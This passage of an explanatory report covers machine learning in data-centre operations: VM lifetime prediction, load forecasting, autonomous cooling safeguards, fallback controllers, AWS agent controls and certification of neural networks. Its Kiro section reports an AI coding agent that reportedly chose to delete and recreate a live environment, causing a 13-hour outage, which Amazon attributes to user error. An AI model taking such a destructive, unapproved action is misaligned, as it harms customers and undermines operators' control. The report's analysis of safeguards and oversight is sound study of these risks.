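| Linear survival model (one weight for each factor) | 0.52 | 97% | 64% |
| Table of survival curves for groups of similar VMs | 0.73 | 38% | 38% |

With the same share of correct flags, the trees would find 700 of every 1,000 long-lived VMs and the neural network would find 580. Even the linear model found more than the network, but more of its flags were wrong, and it ranked VMs by lifetime little better than chance.

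The result fits Rudin's argument that complex models often have no advantage on tables with meaningful columns. Google's inputs included the VM's size, its location and whether it had a solid-state drive. But the engineers compared only one fairly standard neural network with trees, and only on Google's data. A larger network, or one given more detailed inputs, might have done better.

Google's engineers also could not put a model into production unless people could interpret it, according to Ling and colleagues. The engineers first tried the table of survival curves, in which anyone can look up how long similar VMs have lasted, but it was inaccurate and took up too much space. They settled on trees as the best combination of accuracy and explainability. The final model adds up the outputs of 2,000 trees, too many for a person to read, but the engineers could still rank its inputs by influence.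 The most influential was whether Google had admitted the VM under a special policy that skips the usual quota check.

#### Running the model inside the scheduler

Google built the model into Borg, where the median prediction takes 9 microseconds. At that speed, updating the lifetime predictions for 100 VMs would add less than a millisecond to a scheduling decision, so it is practical to correct predictions often.

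Speed was only one reason Google built the model into Borg. If the model had run on separate servers, Borg would have had to manage those servers while also depending on them for predictions, so a fault in either could have disabled the other. Building the model into Borg also let Google test each new version together with the rest of the scheduler and install it on a few machines before the others. This precaution was worthwhile because one early deployment contained a bug that called the model incorrectly.

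Google's scheduler uses the predictions only to choose between servers that tie on more important goals, such as spreading work out so that one fault cannot stop all of it. A wrong prediction therefore cannot override those goals. Among tied servers, NILAS, the method that Google put into production, prefers one whose other VMs should run at least as long as the new VM, so that adding it does not keep the server occupied for longer.

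LAVA, the method the paper is named after, has more influence. It fills gaps on a server with VMs predicted to last less than a tenth as long as the ones already there, so even a badly wrong prediction is unlikely to keep the server occupied for longer. If a server is still occupied after its deadline, LAVA counts this as a misprediction and treats the server as one for longer-lived VMs.

In simulations based on records from 24 groups of servers, LAVA increased the share of empty servers by an average of 6.5 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for NILAS and 5.0 for Google's reconstruction of Microsoft's ambitious method. Each point makes another 1% of a group's capacity available. In production, Google observed a 4-point gain across the VM family where it had fully deployed NILAS. LAVA's figures come only from simulation, so the real-world evidence supports NILAS, which gives the model less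 influence.

NILAS would have gained 9.5 points in the simulations with perfect predictions. Google therefore still has a financial reason to use a more accurate model, including a neural network if one outperforms the trees.

### When the latest reading is a good forecast

Load is often easier to predict than lifetime. IMDEA Software's *Is Machine Learning Necessary for Cloud Resource Usage Forecasting?* (2023) describes a study of public records from Google, Microsoft, Alibaba and Bitbrains by Christofidi, Papaioannou and Doudali. They found that the use of processors, memory and disks changes very little over periods such as five minutes. This suggests a forecast that needs no training:

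predicted load in the next period = actual load in the last period

Doudali (2025) reported in a talk on the research, *Keep it Simple, Sustainable! When Is ML Necessary in Cloud Resource Management?*, that this rule had an average error of under 10% for Azure's VMs and under 6% for both Bitbrains' VMs and the programs in Google's records. It worked best for whole servers, probably because the busy and quiet programs on a server partly cancel each other out.

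The researchers also examined LSTMs, a type of neural network that processes a sequence of values in order. They seemed very accurate, but a plot of their forecasts looked like a copy of the real load, shifted slightly later in time. The networks had learned to do little more than repeat the latest reading, which the simple rule does without any training.

A forecast can have a low average error and still miss a sudden jump in load. A day contains 288 five-minute periods. If the load changes by one percentage point in 287 of them and jumps by 40 points in the other, a forecast that repeats the last reading has an average error of only 1.1 points. But it misses the jump, the one time a warning would have been useful. Similarly, some medical networks did well on average but missed untreated patients.

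The study gives a reason to avoid an LSTM when it does no better than a simple rule, but it does not show that the simple rule is good enough for every purpose. Doudali still recommends machine learning for individual programs and for processor use, which vary the most. A forecast for the next five minutes also does not help a scheduler decide where to put a VM that may run for months.

Doudali wrote in Computer Architecture Today, a research blog, that cloud providers' production systems still relied on simple formulas, statistics and rules of thumb. Her examples include Google's Autopilot, which adjusts the capacity assigned to each program as its needs change, and Microsoft's Seagull, which forecasts load. In her view, the companies preferred simple methods because machine-learning models are costly to train and run, because the companies needed models they could interpret, and because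 the load was steady. She is an outside researcher, and the companies may have had other reasons.

#### New programs and wasted capacity

A simple history-based forecast is weak for new programs, which have no history. Kiros and Liu (2026), in *Regime-Aware Resource Demand Forecasting for Cloud Scheduling*, used records from Google's servers to test how much this matters. They compared gradient-boosted trees with two simple methods: repeating a program's last value and taking a running average that gives more weight to recent values.

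To avoid overstating the tree models' performance, they excluded measurements that exist only after a program has run and tested the models on data from a later period than the training data. A random split could put the same recurring program in both the training and test data, like the duplicate X-rays in some COVID-19 datasets.

Both simple methods beat the trees on programs that had run many times before, which made up about 95% of the records. The trees were much better at predicting processor use for programs running for the first time, but these made up only 0.56% of the records. Kiros and Liu recommend using trees for new programs and switching to the simple methods once there is enough history.

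In Microsoft's results, trees beat simple rules based on history, but Microsoft was predicting different things, including lifetimes and deployment sizes, and its rules used the history of a customer's VMs in general instead of one recurring program. Whether trees are worth using depends on how closely the next case resembles the last one.

Simple formulas can also be wasteful. Several published methods for oversubscription use cautious estimates of future load, for example by assuming that programs will use 90% of their limit. One method takes the highest of three such estimates, because an estimate that is too low can slow customers' programs. Doudali reported that these predictors were so cautious that they allowed no oversubscription in 94% of the cases her group examined. They freed 2% of resources, while perfect predictions could have freed 61%. Using the last reading as the prediction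 did much better, so providers may be able to reduce the waste by switching to another simple formula. They would still need some margin for sudden increases.

### A new kind of server

Trees and simple formulas both depend on the future resembling the past. A cloud provider regularly breaks that assumption by installing new hardware, which causes distribution shift much as a different X-ray machine does in a hospital.

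Gohil, Dev and colleagues measured the effect with data from Google in *The Importance of Generalizability in Machine Learning for Systems*. They trained models to predict the amount of traffic between a server's processor and its memory, based on the server's hardware and the programs running on it. The data contained 1.2 million examples from four types of server. They then tested the models on a fifth type, code-named Amber, which was not in the training data.

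| Model | Average error on familiar server types | Average error on Amber |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 6.6% | 56% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 6.9% | 57% |
| Neural network | 7.0% | 94% |
| Single decision tree | 7.4% | 57.2% |
| Linear regression | 8.5% | 73.2% |

The neural network was almost as accurate as the best model on familiar servers, but it was the least accurate on Amber. The random forest's 56% error on Amber would make it useless too. If Google had relied on any of these models to place programs on Amber servers, it could have overloaded the servers' memory connections.

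Replacing the network with trees would therefore not have been enough. Gohil and colleagues recommend that the scheduler detect when a model's prediction is unreliable and fall back to a rule that does not use machine learning. This is hard because the correct answer is not available when the model makes its prediction, so the scheduler needs another way to tell.

The researchers used a Bayesian neural network to tell when a prediction was uncertain. An ordinary network has one fixed value for each weight, while a Bayesian network has a range of possible values for each weight and picks one at random each time it runs. The researchers ran the network 100 times on the same input. They used the average if the answers were close together and treated the prediction as uncertain if they were widely spread.

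The spread was 1.2 on familiar servers and 15.6 on Amber, so a scheduler could have ignored the Amber predictions. In another test, the researchers trained the network on only two of the four original server types. Its predictions were fairly accurate and confident for the other two, which ran similar workloads, but still uncertain for Amber. So the network could distinguish a new server that behaved much like the old ones from one that did not, although five server types are too few to show how reliably it can do this.

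### Which reasons concern neural networks in particular?

Accuracy, speed, cost, debugging and safety have all influenced these designs, but only some of them count specifically against neural networks.

| Reason | Evidence | Does it favour simpler models over neural networks? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Ling and colleagues; Gohil and colleagues | Clearly for Google's VM lifetimes, but barely for memory traffic on familiar servers |
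| Speed | Ling and colleagues; Gohil and colleagues | Probably, but neither timed an ordinary network against trees |
| Cost | Computer Architecture Today | Yes, when a simple formula is about as accurate |
| Debugging | Microsoft's engineers; Ling and colleagues | Yes |
| Safety | Barbalho and colleagues; Gohil and colleagues | No, because every model makes errors |

Google's model was 780 times faster than Microsoft's, which implies that Microsoft's took about 7 milliseconds. Both companies used gradient-boosted trees, so the type of model doesn't explain the difference. Google attributes its advantage to building the model into the scheduler, while Microsoft ran its model on separate servers. The Bayesian network took 600 milliseconds to process a batch of 512 inputs on a powerful graphics processor. That is far too slow for a scheduler that must decide within microseconds, although much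 of the delay comes from running the network many times. The network would be fast enough to divide a server's resources every few seconds, or to help engineers design a new server.

The reason most specific to neural networks is that they are harder to debug, which affects safety as well as convenience. When predictions suddenly get worse across a data centre, engineers can repair the fault sooner if they can trace it to one input. Neither Microsoft nor Google published a comparison of repair times for neural networks and simpler models, so their preference rests on engineering experience.

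The safety measures in these systems guard against wrong predictions in general. Microsoft's managers can ignore Resource Central's predictions, Azure's placement method tolerates errors, and Google's NILAS only breaks ties. None of the engineers reported rejecting a neural network because it might cause an outage. The pneumonia researchers, by contrast, rejected theirs because they feared it would harm patients.

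### Where neural networks do have a role

Google has used neural networks for other parts of its infrastructure, including cooling. Its researchers also developed LLAMA, a neural memory allocator, which decides where to keep a program's data in memory. This resembles placing VMs, because a block of memory becomes free only when the program has finished with everything in it. LLAMA predicts how long each piece of data will be needed and groups pieces with similar lifetimes. If a block is still occupied after the expected time, LLAMA moves it to a class with a longer lifetime.

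LAVA takes this method of correcting errors from LLAMA, as Ling and colleagues acknowledge, but makes its predictions with trees. The method works with trees or neural networks. It makes a neural network's mistakes less harmful because the allocator can recover from a wrong prediction without identifying its cause.

The Bayesian network's average error on Amber was 47.7%, lower than any of the simpler models', and it could signal that its prediction was unreliable. It was slightly less accurate on familiar servers, with an error of 8.7%, and its predictions for Amber were still too inaccurate to use. But for a slow decision, such as how much memory to build into a new server, a network that can signal its own uncertainty may be more useful than a slightly more accurate model that cannot.

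## What happens when neural networks act on data centres directly?

Neural networks that control data-centre equipment directly can save energy, and operators use fixed rules and a simpler system that can take over to limit the harm the networks can do. In 2018, Google let deep neural networks run the cooling in several data centres with such safeguards and reported energy savings of about 30%. AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them carry out actions, are harder to contain because one command can delete a whole system. The Financial Times reported that an agent at Amazon chose to delete one in December 2025, while Amazon blamed an engineer's excessive permissions. A year later, Amazon was offering customers ways to let agents work without constant approval, along with new restrictions on what the agents can access.

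### Google's cooling system

Servers give off a lot of heat, and the cheapest way to remove it changes with the weather and the servers' workload. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment, and data-centre managers decided whether to use them. DeepMind said the system had reduced Google's cooling bill by 40%.

The operators learned from the recommendations, for example, that spreading the work over more cooling equipment saves energy. But carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, so the operators asked whether the system could do it for them. Google announced in August 2018 that it could, and MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported that the system was already managing the cooling at several data centres by itself.

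The new system worked in five-minute cycles, according to Gasparik, Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control*. It collected readings from thousands of sensors and passed them to deep neural networks, which predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. It then chose:

the settings with the lowest predicted energy use, among those that satisfy every safety limit

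Google said that eight mechanisms kept the system safe, including these four:

1. The system estimated how confident it was in each possible action and discarded those with low confidence.
2. It checked the chosen action against a list of safety limits that the data centre's operators had written.
3. The data centre's own control system checked the instruction again on arrival, against a separate set of limits.
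4. Operators could end AI control at any time, which returned the cooling to the rules it had followed before.

The first safeguard depends on the system's estimate of how reliable its predictions are, which can be high even when the predictions are wrong. The two sets of limits apply regardless of that estimate, but they can still miss a bad decision that looks ordinary. If a faulty sensor gave too low a temperature for a room, the network might choose a setting that was within every limit but provided too little cooling. An operator would then have to notice and take back control.

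Google also restricted the system to a narrower range of conditions than it could have, accepting smaller savings for safety. When direct control launched, energy efficiency was 12% better than before, and nine months later it was about 30% better. Google attributed the improvement to the growing amount of data. The weather may also have contributed, since cooling takes less energy in winter. Gasparik and colleagues do not say how they allowed for the seasons.

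The 40% saving from the advisory system and the 30% saving under direct control may cover different buildings and periods, so the gap between them does not measure how much the safeguards reduced savings. Google did not report how often the limits blocked an action or operators took over. Those numbers would help show whether the network could have run safely without the safeguards.

### A simple controller that can take over

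Control engineers have a strict version of this design, called the Simplex architecture. It combines a complex controller that performs well but that nobody fully trusts, a simple controller that engineers have thoroughly checked, and a monitor that switches between them. The complex controller can be a neural network. The monitor lets the network act only while the simple controller could still return the equipment to safety after the worst action the network could take next.

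For a server room, the monitor could use a temperature at which it hands control to the simple controller:

handover temperature = highest safe temperature − (fastest warming × time until the next check) − (fastest warming × time the simple controller needs)

Suppose the room must stay below 27°C, it can warm by at most 0.2°C a minute, and the simple controller needs five minutes to stop the warming. If the monitor checks every five minutes, it must switch from the network to the simple controller at 25°C, because the room could warm by 1°C before the next check and by another 1°C before the warming stops. If it checks every minute, it can wait until 25.8°C. Checking more often lets the network stay in control over a wider range of temperatures without adding risk.

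No mistake by the network can overheat this room, because safety depends on the monitor, the simple controller and the estimate of how fast the room can warm. Engineers can test all three. However, the network can never use the warmest two degrees, even when doing so would be safe and would save energy. Google accepted a similar limitation when it restricted its system's range.

The design needs a simple controller that can do the job, even if less efficiently. Fixed rules ran data-centre cooling for years before neural networks did. No short list of rules can read a chest X-ray, which is one reason the fallback in a hospital is usually a radiologist. The design also needs reversible actions. A controller can cool a room that has become too warm, but it cannot restore a deleted database unless someone has kept a copy.

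### Breaking a model on purpose

Microsoft researchers tested how much such safeguards matter by deliberately breaking models on a server. *SOL* (Wang, Berger and colleagues, 2022) describes a framework for the small programs that manage each server in the Azure cloud. Azure had 77 kinds of these programs, and the researchers thought about a third could benefit from learning while they ran. A model that learns on a live server is particularly risky because engineers cannot test in advance what it will learn.

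SOL splits each program into a part that collects data, trains the model and makes predictions, and a part that acts. The acting part keeps running on its own schedule even if no prediction arrives. Every prediction has an expiry time. The developer must also write checks that reject impossible data, measure whether the model is still accurate, and detect signs of harm to customers' programs. If a check fails, SOL substitutes a cautious default or stops the program from acting.

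One of the test programs, SmartOverclock, decided every second whether to run a customer's processor at its normal 1.5 GHz or faster. Higher speeds help a program that is busy calculating but waste electricity on one that is waiting for a disk. SmartOverclock learned the difference by trial and error, choosing a speed at random 10% of the time.

The researchers broke the model so that it always chose the highest speed, and ran it on a program that mostly waited for a disk. Without the safeguard, the server drew 268% more power than with a working model. With the safeguard, it drew 18% more. SOL compared the benefit of the higher speeds with what it would expect at normal speed, found that the higher speeds were not worthwhile, and returned the processor to 1.5 GHz. The random trials continued so that the model had a chance to recover, which probably explains part of the 18%.

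Two other faults needed different safeguards.

| Fault in SmartOverclock | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The model always chooses the highest speed | 268% more power | 18% more power |
| 5% of the processor readings are impossible values | 17% lower performance | No loss |
| Predictions stop for 30 seconds just as the customer's program becomes idle | 36% more power | 3% more power |

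In the last case, the model had learned correctly but its prediction was out of date, so testing its accuracy beforehand would not have prevented the waste. The broken model did no visible harm to a different program that always benefited from a higher speed, so an operator who looked only at that program's performance would have thought the model was working.

Safeguards reduced failures but did not remove them. Another program, SmartMemory, moved less-used data to slower memory while aiming to keep at least 80% of memory accesses in fast memory. On a workload designed to confuse the program, it met this target 66% of the time without safeguards and 90% with them. A third program grew only slightly, from 1,900 lines of code to 1,990, when the researchers rebuilt it in SOL with a full set of checks.

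These experiments used a single server, and the researchers had chosen the faults, so they knew what to look for. The models were also much simpler than deep neural networks. However, the safeguards relied only on the models' inputs, predictions and effects, so the same checks could be used with a neural network, although Wang and colleagues did not try this.

### The Kiro incident

A program like SmartOverclock can choose only from a few speeds, so engineers can work out the worst it can do. An AI agent writes its own commands and can do anything its account has permission to do. Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), began selling agents for this kind of work in December 2025. Amazon's *The first three frontier agents revolutionize how you build, secure, and operate* (2025) claimed that they could work for hours or days without constant intervention.

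In the same month, AWS had an outage involving an agent that its own engineers were using. In *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*, a Financial Times article, Rosner-Uddin (2026) cites four people familiar with the matter who said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, change a system that customers use to examine their cloud costs. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was interrupted for 13 hours. Employees said that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person using them. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which is normally required.

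Amazon published a rebuttal the next day, saying the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. The interruption affected one service, Cost Explorer, in one of the company's 39 regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that it was a coincidence that AI tools were involved, and that Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts unless a user changes that setting. The engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

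The two accounts are compatible on the main point, since excessive permissions made the deletion possible and the agent could still have chosen it. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the system, but it did not explain whether a competent engineer would have considered doing so to make the change Kiro was asked to make. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied in its statement that the agent had deleted anything. Amazon called the interruption brief but did not say how long it lasted.

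The Financial Times account also omits what the engineers had asked Kiro to do and whether anyone saw and approved the plan to delete the environment. If someone did, human review was partly at fault. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and two incidents are too few to show that agents make more mistakes than engineers do. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that they do, but it published no figures.

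The other incident, which happened earlier, is even less clear. Employees told the newspaper that another Amazon tool, Q Developer, had caused it. Amazon first replied that "in both instances" the cause was user error and that the earlier incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". In its rebuttal, Amazon then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the earlier incident affected only an internal system.

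After the December incident, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* argues that introducing this rule only afterwards is hard to square with the claim of simple user error. The rule shows that Amazon no longer wanted one engineer and one agent to be able to change a live system without a second person's review, but not whether it was meant to prevent the engineer's mistakes or the agent's, since a reviewer can catch both.

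A later dispute involved an agent that only gave advice. *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) reports that after several outages on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026, the company said only one had involved AI tools. In that outage, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had taken from outdated internal documents. Amazon said the cause was unrelated to AI. Quinn, a frequent critic of the company, replied that it had too few safeguards to stop one person acting on bad information from causing a wide failure.

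### An outage without a neural network

Ordinary automation has caused much larger failures. Rosner-Uddin notes that neither AI incident was nearly as severe as an AWS outage in October 2025, which lasted 15 hours and took many companies' apps and websites offline, including ChatGPT.

Amazon traced that outage to the software that maintains internet addresses for DynamoDB, a database service on which many other AWS services depend. Several copies of a program update the address list, so that updates continue if one copy fails. One copy ran unusually slowly and replaced a new list with an old one. At almost the same moment, another copy was deleting old lists, including the one that had just come into use. This left DynamoDB with no addresses in Amazon's Northern Virginia region, so other programs could not find it. The automation could not repair the empty list, so engineers restored it by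 hand.

The software followed rules that people had written and could read, but it still failed because nobody had foreseen this sequence of events. A simple limit, such as a ban on removing all of a major service's addresses, might have prevented the outage, just as temperature limits protect a server room from a bad prediction.

Conventional automation controls far more of AWS than agents do, so it has more opportunities to cause a large failure. The smaller size of the agents' known outages therefore doesn't show that agents are safer. Engineers also had a better chance of finding the cause of the conventional automation outage. They could reconstruct the order in which the programs had acted and correct the code, while Amazon has not explained publicly why Kiro would have deleted a system instead of changing it.

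AWS now hopes to find such timing faults before they cause outages. *At re:Invent, AWS accelerates agentic coding with mathematical bug-hunting tools* (Wheatley, 2026) describes a project that combines language models with software for checking mathematical proofs. The language model works out what a program is supposed to do, and the proof software helps to check whether the program does so in every possible case. AWS plans to use the tool on its own services, including DynamoDB. AWS does not have to trust the language model's suggestion of where a fault may lie, because the tool then writes a test to confirm that the fault is real.

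### An agent that mostly reads

By August 2026, the engineers who run Kiro's servers were using an agent to investigate faults. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, when an AI model's answers began to stall before they were complete. Less than 14 minutes later, the agent posted a diagnosis, the evidence for it and a recommended next step. The engineer on call read the report and decided what to do.

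The agent can search logs and settings across dozens of accounts much faster than a tired person. In another case, it matched each error to the group of servers that had handled the request and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two groups. The problem was how the system shared out its limits, though it had looked like a general shortage of capacity.

Somarouthu reports that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data. The agent uses accounts that cannot change anything in the systems it investigates, so a mistaken command to delete one of them would fail. This is a much stronger safeguard than telling the agent not to delete things, because it might misinterpret or fail to follow that instruction. For difficult judgements, the agent also queries models from three different companies and gathers more evidence if their answers differ.

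The 96.9% figure alone is a poor measure of risk, because an investigation with 200 tool calls would still include about six that do something other than read, and a single call can be enough to delete a system. Somarouthu writes that these other calls "can be gated", meaning the team can require approval for them. It therefore matters more that the accounts are read-only.

An agent that cannot change a system can still mislead the person who can, as the outdated advice on Amazon's shopping site did. Somarouthu does not report how often the diagnoses are wrong. The agent also stores engineers' corrections and uses them in every later investigation, so a mistake in this memory can spread. The team has already had such a failure, when the software that records lessons accepted whatever text was waiting.

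AWS gives its customers' agents a similar role. Help Net Security's *AWS gives DevOps teams an AI investigator for firewall incidents* (2026) describes an agent that examines network logs and recent changes to find out why a firewall has blocked legitimate traffic, then presents a plan for people to review.

### Letting agents act without approval

Reviewing every action takes time, and AWS now argues that doing so defeats the purpose of automation. At the company's annual conference in December 2026, its chief executive, Matt Garman, pointed out that small errors add up over a long task, according to ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*. An agent with an independent 0.1% chance of a mistake at each of 1,000 steps would complete them all correctly only about 37% of the time. Garman put the figure at about 35%. He proposed using AWS Greenlight, a service announced on 1 December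 that checks what an agent tries to do against a set of rules. It was available only as a preview, so there was no record yet of how well it works in regular use.

AWS Greenlight gives an AI agent no access to tools or network addresses until someone grants it, according to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026). A language model drafts rules from a company's documents and from records of what its agents have done. The service then uses mathematical logic to look for conflicting rules and indirect routes to things the agent should not reach. Before people approve a change, they can see which of the agent's past actions it would have blocked. Greenlight enforces the approved rules outside the agent's own software, so the agent cannot change or bypass them.

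This resembles the monitor in the Simplex architecture and has the same main advantage, which is that the rules hold however the language model behaves. AWS went further in its launch announcement, saying that agents "can be trusted with even high-stakes tasks" (quoted in TechRadar's *'It's truly unlike anything else out there today'*, 2026).

That does not follow from a proof that an agent will obey its rules. If a rule lets an agent delete only systems labelled "test", and an engineer has put that label on a live system by mistake, the agent could delete the live system without breaking the rule. People must also notice any errors in the rules that the language model drafts. Garman's calculation concerns the chance of doing every step correctly, while Greenlight only prevents forbidden steps, so an agent could still fail at its task by booking the wrong flight within its budget.

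Another new service, IAM for Agents, deals more directly with what employees described in the Kiro incident. Inside IT's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen* explains that it gives each agent its own identity, which other systems can verify, instead of letting it borrow an employee's permissions. An engineer who is allowed to delete a live system could then use an agent that is not, but only if the company gives the agent narrower permissions than the engineer.

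AWS is also making some mistakes easier to reverse. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026) describes a preview feature that gives an agent a separate version of a live database to test its changes on. If the agent ruins that version, the live database is unaffected. Engineers still have to decide when to apply a change to the live database, and a test may not reveal every problem.

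Some services let customers remove human approval in stages. AWS Continuum, which finds and repairs security weaknesses in software, starts in a mode where people must approve each repair, according to The Decoder's *AWS says AI agents lack business context and security, launches two services*. Once a team is confident enough in Continuum, it can allow certain kinds of repair without approval. The team chooses when to switch, so safety depends on how much evidence the team has collected by then.

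Delta Air Lines, one of Greenlight's first users, has so far kept its older precautions. It helped AWS develop the service, but people still supervise the airline's agents, MarketBeat reports. Delta also built its own switch, which can cut off an agent within seconds if the agent's scores in continuing tests cross a set threshold.

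## Why is it hard to certify a neural network for critical infrastructure?

Neural networks are hard to certify because they lack much of the usual evidence for safety-critical software. Engineers normally show that code implements each written requirement and that tests exercise the code, but a network has learned weights instead of written rules. Testing alone cannot make up for this, since it would take about 34,000 years of faultless operation to show that a system fails less than once in 100 million hours. Mathematical proofs can cover every input in a range, and they now work well on small networks, such as those designed to help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. But a proof covers only the property someone thought to specify. Standards and public authorities do not ban neural networks from infrastructure, but they generally call for people or simpler safeguards to limit the harm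 from mistakes.

### How engineers assure ordinary software

Suppose a data centre needs a program that starts a backup fan when a room gets too hot. The engineers first write a requirement, such as "start the backup fan within 10 seconds of the temperature passing 27°C". They then write the code and keep a record linking the requirement to the lines that carry it out. If a line of code serves no requirement, someone has to justify or remove it, because it might do something nobody wanted.

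Testers then measure coverage, the share of the code that their tests run. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires more coverage where a failure would do more harm. For the most critical software, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. If a backup fan should start only when the room is hot and the main fan has stopped, one pair of tests must differ only in the temperature and another only in whether the main fan has stopped.

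The system also has a target failure rate. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, defines four safety integrity levels. For equipment that protects people continuously, the strictest level requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours.

Nobody can show such a low rate for software by testing alone. The standard therefore calls for stricter methods of design, review and testing at the higher levels, on the assumption that careful work on readable code leaves few faults. No formula can calculate a failure rate from the use of these methods, and carefully written software still fails, as Amazon's address-updating programs did in October 2025. But engineers have long experience with this kind of evidence, and much of the evidence is missing for a neural network.

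### What changes when a model learns the rules

If the engineers use a neural network to control the same room, they can still require that the temperature stay below 27°C. But they can't write down the right fan speed for every combination of sensor readings, which is one reason to use a learned model. The training examples take the place of those detailed requirements.

Engineers also cannot link a requirement to particular weights. Each output depends on thousands of weights, and changing one weight can affect the outputs for many inputs. When testers find a fault in ordinary code, an engineer can correct a few lines and work out which tests to repeat. Retraining a network may change every weight, so the old test results are poor evidence about the new version.

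Code coverage reveals little about how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. The program that runs the network mostly multiplies, adds and replaces negative values with zero, so a single input can exercise almost every line. Testers can instead count how many of the network's units their inputs switch on. *Building Verified Neural Networks with Specifications for Systems* (Tan, Zhu and Guo, 2021) describes a testing tool called DeepXplore that constructs inputs to switch on as many units as possible. But a network's behaviour depends on which units are on together, and a network of 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to test. Tan and colleagues note that tests like these can find misbehaviour but cannot prove that there is none.

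### How long would testing take?

With little evidence from requirements and code, an engineer might try to show that a network is safe by running it until the record speaks for itself. If the network fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which that chance falls to 5%:

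(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the network fails less than 1% of the time. The same calculation works for hours of operation and gives the following test times for the safety integrity levels in IEC 61508.

| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures allowed per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Years for one system |
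|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 |
| 2 | Fewer than 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 |
| 3 | Fewer than 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 |
| 4 | Fewer than 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 |

A single failure during the test raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the figure in the last row would rise from 34,000 years to 54,000. Running 1,000 copies at once would cut the 34,000 years to 34, but only if the copies fail independently. Identical networks in similar buildings may all make the same mistake in the same heatwave.

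The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same. An operator who retrains the network, replaces a sensor or installs a new type of server can no longer count on the earlier hours. Google's memory-traffic models, for example, became far less accurate on a new type of server. Attackers also break the assumption by choosing inputs that cause failures instead of drawing them at random. US and allied agencies warned infrastructure operators in December 2025 that AI tools create new routes for attack, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*.

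Simulation is faster than waiting, but it tests the network only on situations that the simulator can produce. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that earlier certification work on an aircraft collision-avoidance system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. If a system passed all of them, and they were a fair sample of real encounters, the upper bound on its failure rate would be two per million encounters. A fleet with 10,000 encounters a day could still have a failure every 50 days.

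Testing can verify less demanding targets. A protection system that acts only in emergencies might need to fail in fewer than one emergency in 1,000, which takes 3,000 successful tests to show. A fallback controller can also lower the reliability required of the network itself. If an independent backup catches 999 of every 1,000 dangerous mistakes, the network can make one every 100,000 hours and the whole system will still meet the strictest target. Testing a thousand copies at once could show that the network meets this lower requirement in under two weeks. The engineers would then need to show that the backup is as reliable as they claim and that it does not fail for the same reasons as the network.

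### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification uses mathematics to check a property for all the inputs in a range, including the ones nobody has tested. A very small network, adapted from an example by Katz and colleagues, shows how it works. The input x is the number of degrees by which a room is above or below its target temperature, and the output y is the urgency of an alarm. The network has two hidden units, a and b:

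a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, −x)

y = a + b

Suppose the engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. A verifier can start by bounding each unit separately. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so y cannot exceed 2. This bound is correct but too loose to settle the question, because it includes the impossible case where a and b both equal 1.

The verifier then splits the problem in two:

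- If x is zero or more, b is 0 and y equals x, so y is at most 1.
- If x is negative, a is 0 and y equals −x, so y is again at most 1.

The property therefore holds for every x in the range. If the engineers had set the limit at 0.8, the verifier would have found a counterexample, such as x = 0.9, where y is also 0.9.

Each unit is either on or off, so every extra unit can double the number of cases. Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Practical tools try to check a property by splitting the problem into as few cases as possible.

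### Collision advice for unmanned aircraft

Katz and colleagues tested their verification method, Reluplex, on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had used a table listing the best advice for each situation, but the table needed more than 2 GB of memory, a lot for certified aircraft hardware. The developers found that they could replace it with 45 small neural networks that took up under 3 MB.

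Each network has 300 hidden units and receives five numbers, including the distance to the other aircraft and both aircraft's speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The advice with the lowest score is used. The networks also produce advice for situations between the table's entries, so checking them against the table would not cover those situations.

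Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard technique for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. It searches for an input that would break the property being checked, and if none exists, the property holds. At first it lets some units violate the rule that negative values become zero. It then repairs these violations one by one, and splits a unit into its "on" and "off" cases only after repairing it five times. The researchers often found that splitting about 10% of the units settled all the others.

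They checked ten properties, including these:

| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
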